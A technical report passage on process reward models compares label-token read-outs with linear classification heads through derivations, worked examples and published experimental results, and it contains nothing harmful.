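*VisualPRM* puts "+" in every assistant turn and scores all the steps in a single pass. This doesn't distort the scores up to and including the first error, because every earlier step was correct. After the first error, the context contains an incorrect step marked "+". When the model scores step 3 of the ticket solution, the context marks 60 − 10 = 40 as correct, and step 3 does follow from that. A test that only requires finding the first error would not reveal the problem, but *VisualPRM* averages the scores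 of all the steps to rank solutions, and its own benchmark requires finding every incorrect step.

Training only up to the first error would remove the mismatch, since the model would never see "-" in an earlier turn. *VisualPRM* compares this with training on all steps. Training on all steps gave a best-of-8 accuracy of 41.1%, against 40.6% for stopping at the first error, and the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps was 62.0, against 61.6. The differences are small, but they suggest that the benefit of the additional labels at least offset the harm from the mismatch.

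Verdicts on one solution can also affect how another is scored. RLHFlow packs its training samples into chunks of 8,192 tokens, a common way to save computing time. Unless the software blocks attention between the samples in a chunk, a step can be scored with verdicts on an unrelated problem in the model's context. Gadetsky and colleagues deliberately place about 13 labelled solutions in one sequence, so that the model can use the earlier ones as examples, and look for the set of labels to which the model assigns the highest overall probability.

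As a side effect, the model gave high scores to sets of labels that placed every solution's first error at step 1, and to sets that marked no errors at all, whatever the solutions contained. Once a few verdicts followed a pattern, the most probable next token was the one that continued it. The team added a penalty that applies when more than roughly three quarters of the labels in a batch fall into these two patterns. They use the "+" and "-" probabilities only as a training signal. The PRM they train with it has a two-layer classification head and scores each solution separately, with the same neutral marker after every step, so its input never contains a verdict.

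## When do the two read-outs compute the same thing?

A PRM that applies a two-token softmax to its label tokens computes the same function as a PRM with a suitable linear classification head. The proof is short. Write u+ and u- for the unembedding vectors of "+" and "-". The two logits are u+ · h and u- · h, so the score is:

score = exp(u+ · h) / (exp(u+ · h) + exp(u- · h))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(u+ · h) gives:

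score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u+ − u-) · h)) = sigmoid((u+ − u-) · h)

This is the formula for a linear head with weights w = u+ − u- and no bias.

Suppose the hidden state after step 1 of the ticket solution is (1.0, −0.5, 0.6), u+ is (2.5, 0.4, 1.5) and u- is (0.9, 0.2, 0.5). The logits are then 3.2 and 1.1, and the two-token softmax gives 0.891. The difference between u+ and u- is (1.6, 0.2, 1.0). Its dot product with the hidden state is 2.1, and the sigmoid of 2.1 is also 0.891.

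The conversion also works in reverse if the head has no bias. A developer can add two tokens to the vocabulary, one with w as its unembedding vector and the other with zeros, and the two-token softmax will reproduce the head's scores. Many unembedding matrices have no bias terms, so a head's bias may have no exact counterpart. A trainable backbone can usually make up for this single missing number. With three label tokens, softmax over their logits matches a linear head with three outputs.

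No single vector w can reproduce the full-vocabulary score, because that score also depends on the logits of all the other tokens. But if the label tokens have a combined probability of 0.99, the two scores differ by at most 0.01.

A linear head and a pair of label tokens can therefore express the same judgements about a given hidden state. If one is more accurate than the other, the difference must come from the training or the input format.

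### Converting a label-token model into a classifier

Developers of search software already rely on this equivalence. Qwen3-Reranker is a language model that judges whether a document meets the requirements of a search query, and its score comes from the logits of "yes" and "no". vLLM's *Score* includes a script that turns the model into a classifier without any training:

1. Look up the vectors for "yes" and "no" in the unembedding matrix.
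2. Subtract the "no" vector from the "yes" vector.
3. Copy the result into a linear head with one output, and set the head's bias to zero if it has one.

Converting the model saves computation. According to vLLM, the original has to compute logits for all 151,669 tokens in the vocabulary, although the score depends on only two. In the smallest version, where the hidden state has 1,024 numbers, that takes about 155 million multiplications per score, compared with 1,024 for the converted head.

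A head trained from scratch can have the same architecture as a converted one. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) describes a new linear head on Qwen3-0.6B that scores candidate answers to multiple-choice questions. It has 1,024 weights and no bias, like the head of the converted Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, so readers can't tell from the architecture alone which model originally used label tokens.

Qwen's example code for the reranker computes the score in both forms. One example applies softmax to the logits of "no" and "yes", and another uses the Sentence Transformers library to return the difference between them, which the library's developers call the log-odds in *Modules*. For the query "What is the capital of China?", the difference is 7.625 for a sentence that names Beijing and −11.375 for one about gravity. A sigmoid converts these to about 0.9995 and 0.00001.

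Some rerankers use only one label token. For bge-reranker-v2-gemma, vLLM's script copies the vector for "Yes" without subtracting one for "No". The resulting score, sigmoid(u · h), equals a two-token softmax in which the second logit is always 0. Unlike a softmax over "Yes" and "No", this score changes if the same amount is added to every logit.

The same subtraction would work for Math-Shepherd's PRM, with "+" and "-" in place of "yes" and "no". The developer would then apply the resulting vector at every step marker. vLLM's general conversion reads only the last token of the input by default, which suits a search reranker but would make a PRM produce only one score for the whole solution.

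Conversion also leaves the input format to the user. According to the model card *zerank 2 reranker seq*, generic classification servers don't apply the converted reranker's original chat template, which can shift the scores.

### Where training starts

Two PRMs that can compute the same functions may still learn differently. Training reaches the backbone through the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state, which is the direction in which a small change to h would increase the loss fastest. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit s is again r − y, and the slope of s with respect to h is w. The gradient is therefore:

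gradient with respect to h = (r − y) w

The starting value of w determines the direction of the first updates to the backbone. Here are three possibilities for step 1 of the ticket solution, which has a target of 1:

| Starting point | w | Score r | Gradient with respect to h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero head | (0, 0, 0) | 0.500 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Random head | (0.02, −0.01, −0.03) | 0.502 | (−0.010, 0.005, 0.015) |
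| Label tokens | (1.6, 0.2, 1.0) | 0.891 | (−0.174, −0.022, −0.109) |

If the head starts at zero, the first update leaves the backbone unchanged but changes the head's weights w, whose gradient is (r − y)h. Under plain gradient descent, if the first batch has equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps, the new w points from the average hidden state of the incorrect steps towards that of the correct ones. From the second update onwards, the backbone therefore receives a gradient along a direction estimated from the labels.

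A random head sends a gradient to the backbone immediately, but in an arbitrary direction. The three-number example also understates the gradient's size. *Qwen2.5-Math-7B / config.json*, the configuration file of a 7-billion-parameter model, lists a standard deviation of 0.02 for randomly initialised weights. A random w has one weight for each of the 3,584 numbers in the hidden state, so its length is about 0.02 × √3,584, or 1.2. If those numbers are typically around 1 in size, s will often be above 1 or below −1, and an untrained head could start with a score of 0.23 or 0.77 instead of 0.5.

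With label tokens such as "Yes" and "No", w starts as a direction that the backbone learned in pretraining. Moving the hidden state along this direction makes "Yes" more likely relative to "No". This starting point is useful only if the input leads the model to answer a question about the step. Otherwise, the difference between the two logits may have little to do with whether a step such as 60 − 10 = 40 is correct.

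However, a classification head's starting weights can be chosen separately from the type of read-out. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) initializes the classification heads of instruction-tuned models with the vocabulary vectors for the expected answers, such as "Yes" and "No", and includes an instruction in the input to respond with one of them. For base models, it gives no instruction and starts the heads with random weights, scaled so that the two classes are equally likely at first. A PRM developer could likewise initialize a classification head with the vocabulary vectors for a pair of label tokens, so that it starts with the same scores as those tokens.

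### What the full-vocabulary loss adds

The next-token loss has one part for the choice between the labels and another for the probability that goes to other tokens, and this split is exact. Write p+ and p- for the full-vocabulary probabilities of the two labels, and r for the two-token score. Then p+ = r(p+ + p-) and p- = (1 − r)(p+ + p-). Taking logarithms splits the loss into two terms:

full-vocabulary loss = two-token loss − log(p+ + p-)

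The cross-entropy loss over the full vocabulary is the sum of two terms. The first is the loss over only the "+" and "-" tokens, which is the same cross-entropy that a classification head would have. The second is the negative log of the total probability the model gives those two tokens. This term is the same whether the target is "+" or "-", so it carries no information about whether the step is correct and only rewards the model for answering with a label. The split also holds for soft labels, because their two weights add up to 1.

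The second term can still affect the score because it raises both label logits but raises the more probable label's logit more, which favours whichever label is already more probable. For the example with a two-token score of 0.891 and a combined label probability of 0.734, the term pushes the logit of "+" up by 0.237 and that of "-" up by 0.029 (in units of the learning rate, treating the logits as free parameters). If the correct label were "-", the two-token loss would push the logit of "+" down by 0.891, so the two terms together would still move the score toward the correct label.

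Both upward pushes are proportional to 1 − (p+ + p-), so this effect fades as the model learns to answer only with labels. A developer can also remove the second term from the start by computing the loss from the label logits alone.

### Which weights change

The published dimensions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B show how much the two read-outs differ in size. Its vocabulary has 152,064 entries, and its unembedding matrix is separate from the input embeddings. *Upload folder using huggingface_hub* lists files totaling 15.23 billion bytes for a model with the same dimensions, or about 7.62 billion parameters at two bytes each.

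| Component | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Linear head, one output, no bias | 3,584 |
| Linear head, one output, with bias | 3,585 |
| Vectors of two label tokens | 7,168 |
| Two-layer head of Qwen's PRMs, with biases | 12,855,810 |
| Whole unembedding matrix | 544,997,376 |
| Whole language model | 7,615,616,512 |

The unembedding matrix makes up about 7% of the language model, so replacing it with a linear head saves about 1.1 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A label-token PRM needs only two of the matrix's 152,064 vectors to compute a two-token score, but language-model software usually stores and applies all of them.

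The full-vocabulary loss produces a gradient for every vector in the matrix, because lowering the probability of an unrelated token reduces the loss. The two-token loss produces gradients only for u+ and u-, and these are equal and opposite. Each update therefore changes the difference u+ − u- by twice as much as it would change the weights of a one-output head with the same learning rate. For this reason alone, two PRMs that start with identical scores and train on identical data can end up with different scores.

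LoRA often leaves the unembedding matrix frozen. This fixes u+ − u−, so the backbone has to learn to produce hidden states that score correctly along that direction. A new classification head normally trains with the adapter.

The opposite approach is to freeze the backbone and train only the read-out. *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2021) describes this for the unembedding matrix and calls it "head tuning". With a two-token loss, this reduces to logistic regression on fixed hidden states, the same problem as training a linear head. The loss has no poor local minima, so the starting point should matter little when there are plenty of labels. With fewer than 3,584 labelled steps, its effect can be permanent. Under plain gradient descent, each update adds multiples of the training hidden states to w, so any part of w at right angles to all of them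 keeps its initial value.

The two read-outs also differ when a model uses the same table for its input embeddings and its unembedding matrix, as some models do, especially small ones. Training "+" and "-" as label tokens then also changes how the model processes these symbols in its input. This is a particular concern for mathematics, where the "-" in 60 − 10 may be the same token that the PRM uses to label a step. The full-vocabulary loss would also change the input embeddings of all the other tokens.

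A separate classification head avoids this problem because updates to it don't change the input embeddings, even if the head starts as a copy of vocabulary vectors. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* keeps its new heads separate from the input embeddings for all models, and the head-tuning experiments also separate the unembedding matrix from the embeddings before training it. When vLLM converts a model with a shared table, it copies the label vectors from the input embeddings. For example, according to the zerank 2 card, the head's weights are row 9,454 of the embedding table.

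### Heads with no label-token equivalent

The equivalence fails once a head has a nonlinear function between its layers, like the ReLU in the head of Qwen's PRMs. Write A and a for the first layer's weights and biases, v for the difference between the second layer's two weight vectors, and c for the difference between its two biases. The score is then:

score = sigmoid(v · ReLU(Ah + a) + c)

Suppose the relevant part of the hidden state is a single number x, and the head computes the logit s = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1. No pair of label tokens can match this head. Its logit is 1 when x is 2 or −2 and −1 when x is 0, so it accepts steps at 2 and −2 and rejects those at 0. At x = 0, a linear logit, such as the difference between two label tokens' logits, equals the average of its values at 2 and −2. A linear head that accepts steps at both of those values must therefore also accept steps at 0.

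A trainable backbone could still make up for this by separating the two groups before the read-out. vLLM handles linear and two-layer heads separately. Its general conversion assumes a single linear layer, while Qwen's PRMs have their own model class, which discards any unembedding weights in the file.

The gradient also differs, because with a two-layer head it passes back through the second layer, the ReLU and then A. If both layers start with random weights, the first updates to the backbone go in an arbitrary direction that varies with the hidden state, since different inputs activate different ReLU units.

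### Between a head and a label token

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built the GSM8K verifier, the early ORM with a two-parameter head. They reserved one token in the vocabulary for the model's prediction of whether a solution is correct. At every token of the solution, the model takes the reserved token's logit, multiplies it by a gain g and adds a bias b:

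prediction = g(u · h) + b

This read-out is a linear head with weights gu and bias b, whose vector u is stored in the unembedding matrix. Because u is also trainable, the model has as much freedom as it would with an ordinary linear head. It has no competing "incorrect" token and no softmax between labels. Cobbe and colleagues usually trained the prediction with squared error and found that switching to cross-entropy had a negligible effect.

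This design lets the same model keep predicting text, since the other tokens' logits retain their usual meaning, and the team trained it on both tasks at once. The gain and bias probably also help with scale, because the targets are 0 and 1 and a token that never appears in ordinary text tends to have a very negative logit.

A more recent reranker, zerank-2, divides its logit by 5 before applying the sigmoid, according to vLLM's *Scoring Usages*, so a logit of 5 becomes 0.73 instead of 0.99. Scaling by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking of individual documents or steps, but it could change the ranking of whole solutions if a PRM multiplies their step scores.

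A PRM with reserved label tokens has to learn their output vectors much as it would learn a new head, but those vectors may start out similar to each other. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), a study of tokens that models rarely or never saw in training, explains that the output vectors of such tokens all receive similar updates and end up pointing in a similar direction. This lets the model give very negative logits to tokens that are never the right prediction. If u+ and u- are nearly equal, their difference is close to zero, so the two-token score starts near 0.5 for every step and sends almost no gradient to the backbone. The pair then behaves more like a head initialized at zero than one initialized randomly.

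The full-vocabulary loss behaves differently at the start of training. If the two reserved tokens have a combined probability of one in a million, the second term of the loss is about 13.8, while the choice between the labels contributes only about 0.7. The first updates would mostly teach the model to produce a label at all. A developer could avoid most of this effect by copying the vectors for "Yes" and "No" into the reserved positions, or by using the two-token loss.

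*To See the Unseen* (2026) offers some evidence that models are slow to learn unused tokens. The embeddings of Gemma 3's 99 unused tokens were more alike than those of 100 randomly chosen ordinary tokens, especially in the smaller models. When fine-tuned on a symbolic reasoning task, models reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps if the symbols were adjectives or letters, but took about 5,000 steps if they were unused tokens. *To See the Unseen* suggests that the similar embeddings may be the cause. However, these tokens were symbols within the problems, so the model had to tell many of them apart. A PRM needs to learn only two fixed labels, so the tenfold gap is a poor guide to how much longer it would take to train with reserved labels.

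## Which read-out is more accurate?

A linear head and a pair of label tokens can express the same scores, so only an experiment can show whether one is more accurate in practice. That would mean training one backbone twice on the same step labels, once with each read-out, and giving both PRMs the same tests. No published experiment appears to do this, although a small comparison in an appendix would be easy to miss.

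The closest experiments score whole responses rather than individual steps. The best controlled of them is in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which leaves reward models for intermediate steps to future work.

### A linear head against the probability of "Yes"

Razin and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One kind computes its score by applying a new linear head to the hidden state at the end of the response. The other takes as input the response followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and its score is the probability of "Yes" over the full vocabulary. They trained all the weights in both kinds, used the same learning rate and repeated each run with three random seeds.

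They trained each kind once on 2,000 pairs of chat responses from the UltraFeedback dataset and once on 1,000 pairs of maths solutions from RewardMATH. Each of the seven test sets has 200 pairs, and the reward model has to score the better response higher, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the six language models.

| Test set | Chat training, head | Chat training, "Yes" | Maths training, head | Maths training, "Yes" |
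|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 75.2 | 71.4 | 48.7 | 54.0 |
| Chat, paraphrased | 68.7 | 66.7 | 46.7 | 53.0 |
| Chat, in French | 64.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 | 55.2 |
| Chat, in Spanish | 66.2 | 67.2 | 48.5 | 54.8 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 56.5 | 97.1 | 97.9 |
| RewardBench maths | 51.3 | 49.7 | 98.8 | 91.8 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 78.6 | 60.4 | 64.5 |

The "Yes" read-out is more accurate in nine of the fourteen comparisons, but four of those are chat tests of models trained on maths, where neither read-out does much better than guessing. In the other ten comparisons, each read-out is more accurate in five.

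For a PRM, the most relevant results are the two maths tests after maths training. On RewardMATH, the two read-outs differ by less than one point, or between one and two pairs out of 200. On RewardBench maths, the classification head is ahead by 7 points, or 14 pairs. This is the largest gap in the table, but it comes from a single test set.

The loss also differed. Razin and colleagues trained the head on pairs, with a loss that depends only on the difference between the two scores:

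pairwise loss = −log sigmoid(score of better response − score of worse response)

They trained the other model on one response at a time, with "Yes" as the target for the better response in each pair and "No" for the worse one. The pairwise loss matches the test, which also compares two responses. It also suits chat data, where quality is relative. If one pair has responses worth 9 and 7 out of 10, and another has responses worth 5 and 3, the targets are "Yes" for the 5 and "No" for the 7, which a model that judges quality accurately can't satisfy. The pairwise loss avoids this conflict. The conflict doesn't arise in maths, because a solution is right or wrong regardless of the other response in its pair. This could explain why the head leads by almost 4 points on chat but not on RewardMATH. Step labels resemble the maths case, because they apply to each step on its own.

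Changing the loss can shift accuracy by this much even when the read-out stays the same. *MASPRM* (2025), which presents a PRM for groups of cooperating language models, compares losses under the label "head-type". With a 7-billion-parameter PRM, a pairwise loss beat squared error on all four datasets, by 0.3 to 9.6 points.

The prompts also differ, since only the "Yes" model's prompt includes a question about correctness. A developer could append the same question to the input when using a classification head, but Razin and colleagues did not try this.

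### Why similar results are plausible

Razin and colleagues also worked out how one small training update changes the score of a different response, assuming that the hidden states stay fixed. Write h for the hidden state of the response being tested, and h₁ and h₀ for those of the better and worse training responses. For the linear head, the change is proportional to:

h · h₁ − h · h₀

The score rises if the tested response resembles the better training response more than the worse one. For the probability of "Yes", the change is proportional to:

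P(Yes) × (c₁ h · h₁ + c₀ h · h₀)

Here c₁ lies between 0 and 2, and c₀ between −2 and 1. Both formulas depend on the responses mainly through their hidden states, so Razin and colleagues expect the two models to generalise similarly.

c₀ can be positive, so training on a bad response can raise the score of a similar one. Suppose that, for both the training response and the tested one, the model gives "Yes" and "No" a probability of 0.001 each and gives 0.9 to the same unrelated token. Then c₀ is about 0.8. Training the model to answer "No" takes probability away from the unrelated token, and "Yes" gains some of it.

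This effect comes from the full-vocabulary softmax. If the model normalises over "Yes" and "No" alone, both in training and in scoring, the coefficient becomes:

c₀ = −2b(1 − a)

where a is the score of the tested response and b that of the bad training response. This is never positive. It is one more reason to compute the loss from the label logits alone, at least while the model still gives much of its probability to other tokens.

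The implicit reward models in the paper's title work differently. They have no verdict token and score a response by how much more probable it has become since training began. In one experiment, Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer answers that agree with a statement, then replaced the answers with paraphrases. Implicit reward models ranked only about 2% of the paraphrased pairs correctly, while the linear head and the probability of "Yes" both ranked all of them correctly. The weakness of implicit reward models is therefore not evidence against verdict tokens.

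### The comparison in *Generative Verifiers*

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) reach a conclusion slightly more favourable to label tokens. They trained verifiers, which this report calls ORMs, from Google's Gemma models. For their direct verifier, they append "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" to a complete solution and use the probability of "Yes" over the full vocabulary as the score. Their baseline, which they call discriminative, applies a sigmoid to the logit of a special vocabulary token, much like the verifier of Cobbe and colleagues. The experiment therefore compares two uses of vocabulary logits and doesn't test a newly attached layer.

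Two of the three training tasks were joining the last letters of a list of words and sorting the words alphabetically. For these, the verifiers trained on lists of two to four words and then judged solutions for longer lists. The third task was GSM8K, with up to 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions for each of about 7,200 training problems. In best-of-N accuracy, the direct verifier performed "comparably or slightly better" than the baseline across the tasks.

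Generative verifiers also beat the baseline at all three model sizes tested (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 9B) when trained on GSM8K and tested on the harder MATH problems. They did better both in best-of-N and in classifying single solutions as right or wrong. The agreement across sizes makes a chance result less likely, but it doesn't show that the read-out caused the improvement, because the generative verifiers and the baseline also differed in the same other ways at each size.

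The most important of these differences is co-training. By default, the direct verifier also learned to write correct solutions:

total loss = verification loss + λ × loss on the text of correct solutions

The weight on the extra training task, λ, was 1/4 for GSM8K and 1/3 for the word tasks. Setting λ to zero made verification worse on every task, for verifiers with and without written reasoning. Setting it too high also hurt. The direct verifier's small lead over the baseline therefore includes the benefit of a training task that the baseline didn't have. In a fair comparison, with λ = 0 for the direct verifier, the lead would shrink and might disappear or reverse.

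In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues count co-training on solution generation and verification as an advantage of the label-token approach, since one loss covers both tasks. But a model with a classification head can also be co-trained. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier on both tasks, and *Generative Verifiers* cites a reward model that keeps a separate language-modelling head during training for a similar purpose and discards it afterwards.

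Poor tuning is less of a concern here than it often is with baselines, because the team searched more widely for the baseline than for the direct verifier, covering six learning rates, three weight decays and four dropout rates. However, the baseline's best learning rate was 10⁻⁷, the lowest they tried, so a lower one might have worked better. The direct verifier usually did best at 2 × 10⁻⁶, 20 times higher.

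That gap also matters for the experiment by Razin and colleagues, who used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for both read-outs. If the best rates differ as much in their setting, a shared rate could favour one read-out. Tuning each one separately on held-out data would be fairer.

### Written reasoning is a separate change

The large gains in *Generative Verifiers* come from a version that writes out its reasoning before it answers "Yes" or "No". For each solution it samples 32 pieces of reasoning and averages the resulting probabilities of "Yes". The abstract reports an improvement from 37.9% to 53.5% on the abstract algebra questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The lower figure is the accuracy of the solution-writing model without any verifier, so the full 15.6 points aren't a gain over the baseline verifier. The results for all four maths subjects, with verifiers trained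 only on grade-school maths, show how much smaller that gain is:

| MMLU subject | No verifier (%) | Baseline verifier (%) | With written reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

The gain over the baseline is between 0.5 and 3.5 points and is larger on the harder subjects. The verifier also uses far more computation. To choose among 32 solutions, it generates 1,024 pieces of reasoning, while the baseline needs only 32 forward passes. Part of the gain remains without averaging, since one piece of reasoning per solution could still beat the baseline on college mathematics.

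Reasoning helps because the model can work through 60 − 10 before it judges the result. This doesn't require reading the final verdict from a label token, since a classification head could read the hidden state after the same text. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues cite an example, *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, in which the model writes a critique and a separate head then produces the score.

The same caution applies to GenPRM, a process reward model (PRM) by Zhao, Liu and colleagues. Before judging each step, it writes out reasoning and checks the step with code. If GenPRM beats a PRM with a classification head, the cause could be the reasoning, the code or the read-out. Isolating the read-out would require both PRMs to judge the step immediately, or both to reason first.

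### Comparisons between published PRMs

Published PRMs with different read-outs usually differ in their training data as well. Xia and colleagues compared ReasonEval-Mistral-7B, which has a three-class head, with Math-Shepherd's Mistral-7B PRM, which predicts "+" or "-". On MR-MATH, a set of solutions to competition problems, ReasonEval was better at finding wrong steps, with an F1 of 68.6 against 60.0. On the original problems of MR-GSM8K, which come from grade-school maths, Math-Shepherd scored higher, with an F1 of 73.4 against 62.9.

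One simple explanation for the reversal is the difference in training data. ReasonEval was trained on PRM800K's human labels for competition problems, while Math-Shepherd's automatic labels also cover GSM8K. Each PRM did better on the kind of problem where its training data were stronger. Either read-out could still have a real advantage, but there is no way to separate it from the effect of the training data in these results.

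Another pair of PRMs comes closer to sharing the same labels. The Qwen team trained a classification head on Math-Shepherd's data, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and tested it on ProcessBench next to Math-Shepherd's own label-token PRM. These are the F1 scores:

| PRM | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
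| Label tokens, Mistral-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |

The label tokens have a slightly higher average F1, despite a backbone without Qwen's specialised training in mathematics. This lead is weak evidence in their favour, given the two accuracies that F1 combines. On Omni-MATH, the PRM with the head located 4.0% of the errors and passed 95.0% of the sound solutions, while the label-token PRM located 14.2% and passed 73.0%. The head's PRM accepted nearly everything, which lowers F1 sharply.

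A higher threshold would make the model flag more steps, which might raise its F1. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the read-out with the effects of the backbone and the threshold. A measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, such as the area under the curve for individual steps, would at least remove the threshold's effect.

Both averages are also very low. Math-Shepherd's hard labels can train a PRM to accept recoverable errors, and a better read-out or backbone cannot be expected to fix that.

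### What else moves accuracy

In Qwen's study, training data made a large difference even when the read-out stayed the same. Its PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data has an average F1 of 28.9, compared with 56.5 for its PRM trained on PRM800K with the same backbone and head. *FreePRM* (2025) also uses the 28.9 figure as its supervised baseline.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports a similar effect for reward models trained on outcomes. Its model scores every token, and one way to judge a step is by the change in score from the end of the previous step to the end of this one. With the same Llama-3.1-8B backbone and training method, average F1 on ProcessBench was 23.7 after training on general preference data and 44.9 after training on maths.

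The position of the read-out can matter too. *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) compares a PRM that averages the hidden states of all tokens with one that reads only the last token. The average includes many hidden states that formed before the model had seen the whole solution. The area under the curve was 0.61 with averaging and 0.73 with the last token. When there were enough candidate solutions to choose from, selecting with the averaging PRM gave lower accuracy than using no PRM (40.6% against 43.1%), while the last-token PRM raised accuracy to 50.6%.

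A label-token PRM always takes its score from a single position. If a study compared it with a head that averages, the label-token PRM could be more accurate simply because it doesn't average. But averaging doesn't always reduce accuracy. Yang and colleagues found almost no loss, and Razin and colleagues saw similar results when their linear head used an average instead of the last hidden state.

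The table compares these effects with the best available estimate for the read-out. The measures differ, so the comparison gives only a rough sense of scale.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and solutions (Qwen) | Backbone, head | F1 of 28.9 or 56.5 |
| Training data (*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*) | Backbone, training method | F1 of 23.7 or 44.9 |
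| Averaging or last token (*Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning*) | Each position sees only earlier text | Area under the curve of 0.61 or 0.73 |
| Loss (*MASPRM*, 7B) | Backbone, source of training data | Gains of 0.3 to 9.6 points |
| Head design (Yang and colleagues) | Backbone, data | Accuracy of 60.5% to 64.8% |
| Read-out, loss and prompt (Razin and colleagues) | Backbones, data | Head between 7.0 points ahead and 6.8 behind |

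Even the comparison in the last row doesn't isolate the effect of the read-out, because the loss and the prompt also changed. Developers who want a more accurate PRM have more reason to start with the training data.

Researchers comparing labelling methods can control for the read-out by using the same one when they retrain each method. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* does this for three automatic labelling methods, Math-Shepherd, OmegaPRM and SCAN, using the same two-layer classification head for each. A test of the read-outs would need to keep the labels fixed and change only the read-out.

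## Which read-out needs fewer labelled steps?

Human step labels are expensive, so a developer with only 1,000 of them may care more about which read-out performs better with few labels than about which wins at 800,000. The argument for label tokens is that words like "Yes" and "No" steer the backbone's first updates in a useful direction, whereas a new head has to learn that direction from the labels. If so, label tokens should need fewer labelled steps, but their lead should shrink as labels accumulate and mostly vanish if the label words have no relevant meaning. The controlled tests come from text classification, and the best known are several years old.

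### Label words against new heads in text classification

*How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021) compared two ways of fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter model that fills in a masked word using the text on both sides. One version had a new classification head. The other received the text inside a prompt with a masked word, and its loss compared only the label words that could fill the gap, such as "Yes" and "No". Le Scao and Rush trained both versions on eight tasks, with 10 examples up to the full dataset, and ran each setting four times.

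They measure how many training examples the prompt saves. If the label-word model reaches 80% accuracy with 500 examples and the head needs 800, the prompt saves 300 examples at that accuracy. They average this saving over the range of accuracies that both models reach.

As a control, they replaced the label words with random first names, which mean nothing for the task until the model has been trained. The table shows the average number of examples saved for five of the tasks. A negative number means the version listed first needed more examples.

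| Task | Label words over head | Names over head | Label words over names |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 3,506 | 3,355 | 150 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 752 | 453 | 299 |
| RTE (like MNLI, but smaller) | 282 | −122 | 404 |
| CB (like MNLI, with 250 examples) | 90 | 12 | 78 |
| WiC (same sense of a word?) | −424 | −70 | −354 |

The first column supports the hypothesis on every task except WiC. The last column is a better test because only the label words change. On CB and RTE, the meaning of those words accounts for most or all of the saving in labelled examples. On MNLI, it accounts for only 150 of the 3,506 examples saved, with an uncertainty of 252. Nearly all of the MNLI saving therefore came from something else, most likely the prompt, which the classification head did not have but could have been given.

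Le Scao and Rush also report the best run at each size, which favours whichever version fails more often, and the best prompt for each task, which favours the label words.

The same pattern shows up with far fewer examples. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, gave the same RoBERTa model 16 examples per class and averaged the results over five random samples of the data. For film reviews, the prompt was "It was" followed by a masked word. These are the accuracies after training on 32 reviews:

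| Words for positive / negative | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| great / terrible | 92.7 | 0.9 |
| cat / dog | 91.5 | 1.4 |
| dog / cat | 86.2 | 5.4 |
| terrible / great | 83.2 | 6.9 |
| New head, no prompt | 81.4 | 3.8 |

Even the reversed words did no worse than the head, although they start in exactly the wrong direction, so a useful starting direction can't be the whole explanation. After "It was", the model is about to predict an adjective, so its hidden state at the mask probably already separates good reviews from bad ones, and almost any pair of words can be trained to use that difference. The head used the hidden state at a different position, the start of the bare review.

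The meaning of the words mattered more on SNLI, a three-way task like MNLI. Using "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" gave 77.2%, assigning the same words to the wrong classes gave 60.6%, and the classification head gave 48.4%.

With hand-written prompts, label words beat the head on 12 of 15 tasks. The head did better at classifying question types (88.8% against 84.8%), detecting paraphrases (an F1 of 76.6 against 74.5) and, by a wide margin, judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Gao and colleagues suggest that the grammar result arises because ungrammatical sentences are too unlike the model's pretraining text. Label words help when the model would naturally write the verdict next, and it isn't obvious that it would do so after a reasoning step such as 60 − 10 = 40.

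On SNLI, the lead closed at about 256 examples per class, or 768 in total. That result is for the full method, which also puts worked examples in the input, so it doesn't show when label words alone would lose their advantage.

### Newer comparisons with decoder models

RoBERTa is small and bidirectional, unlike the backbone of a PRM. The closest test with a large decoder is in *SALSA* (Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben Zaken, 2025). *SALSA* fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on RTE, which has about 2,400 training examples, once with a linear head and once with a softmax over the label tokens. The model with the label-token softmax learned faster and stayed ahead on both the training and the validation data.

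Both versions used the same hyperparameters, which the team did not tune. If these were the paper's standard settings, each update used 50 examples and training lasted six epochs, or fewer than 300 updates. Under those settings, the learning rate was still rising for the first 100 updates. A new head might have caught up with a higher learning rate or more updates. The curves also plot accuracy against training steps at only one dataset size, so they do not show how accuracy changes with the number of labels.

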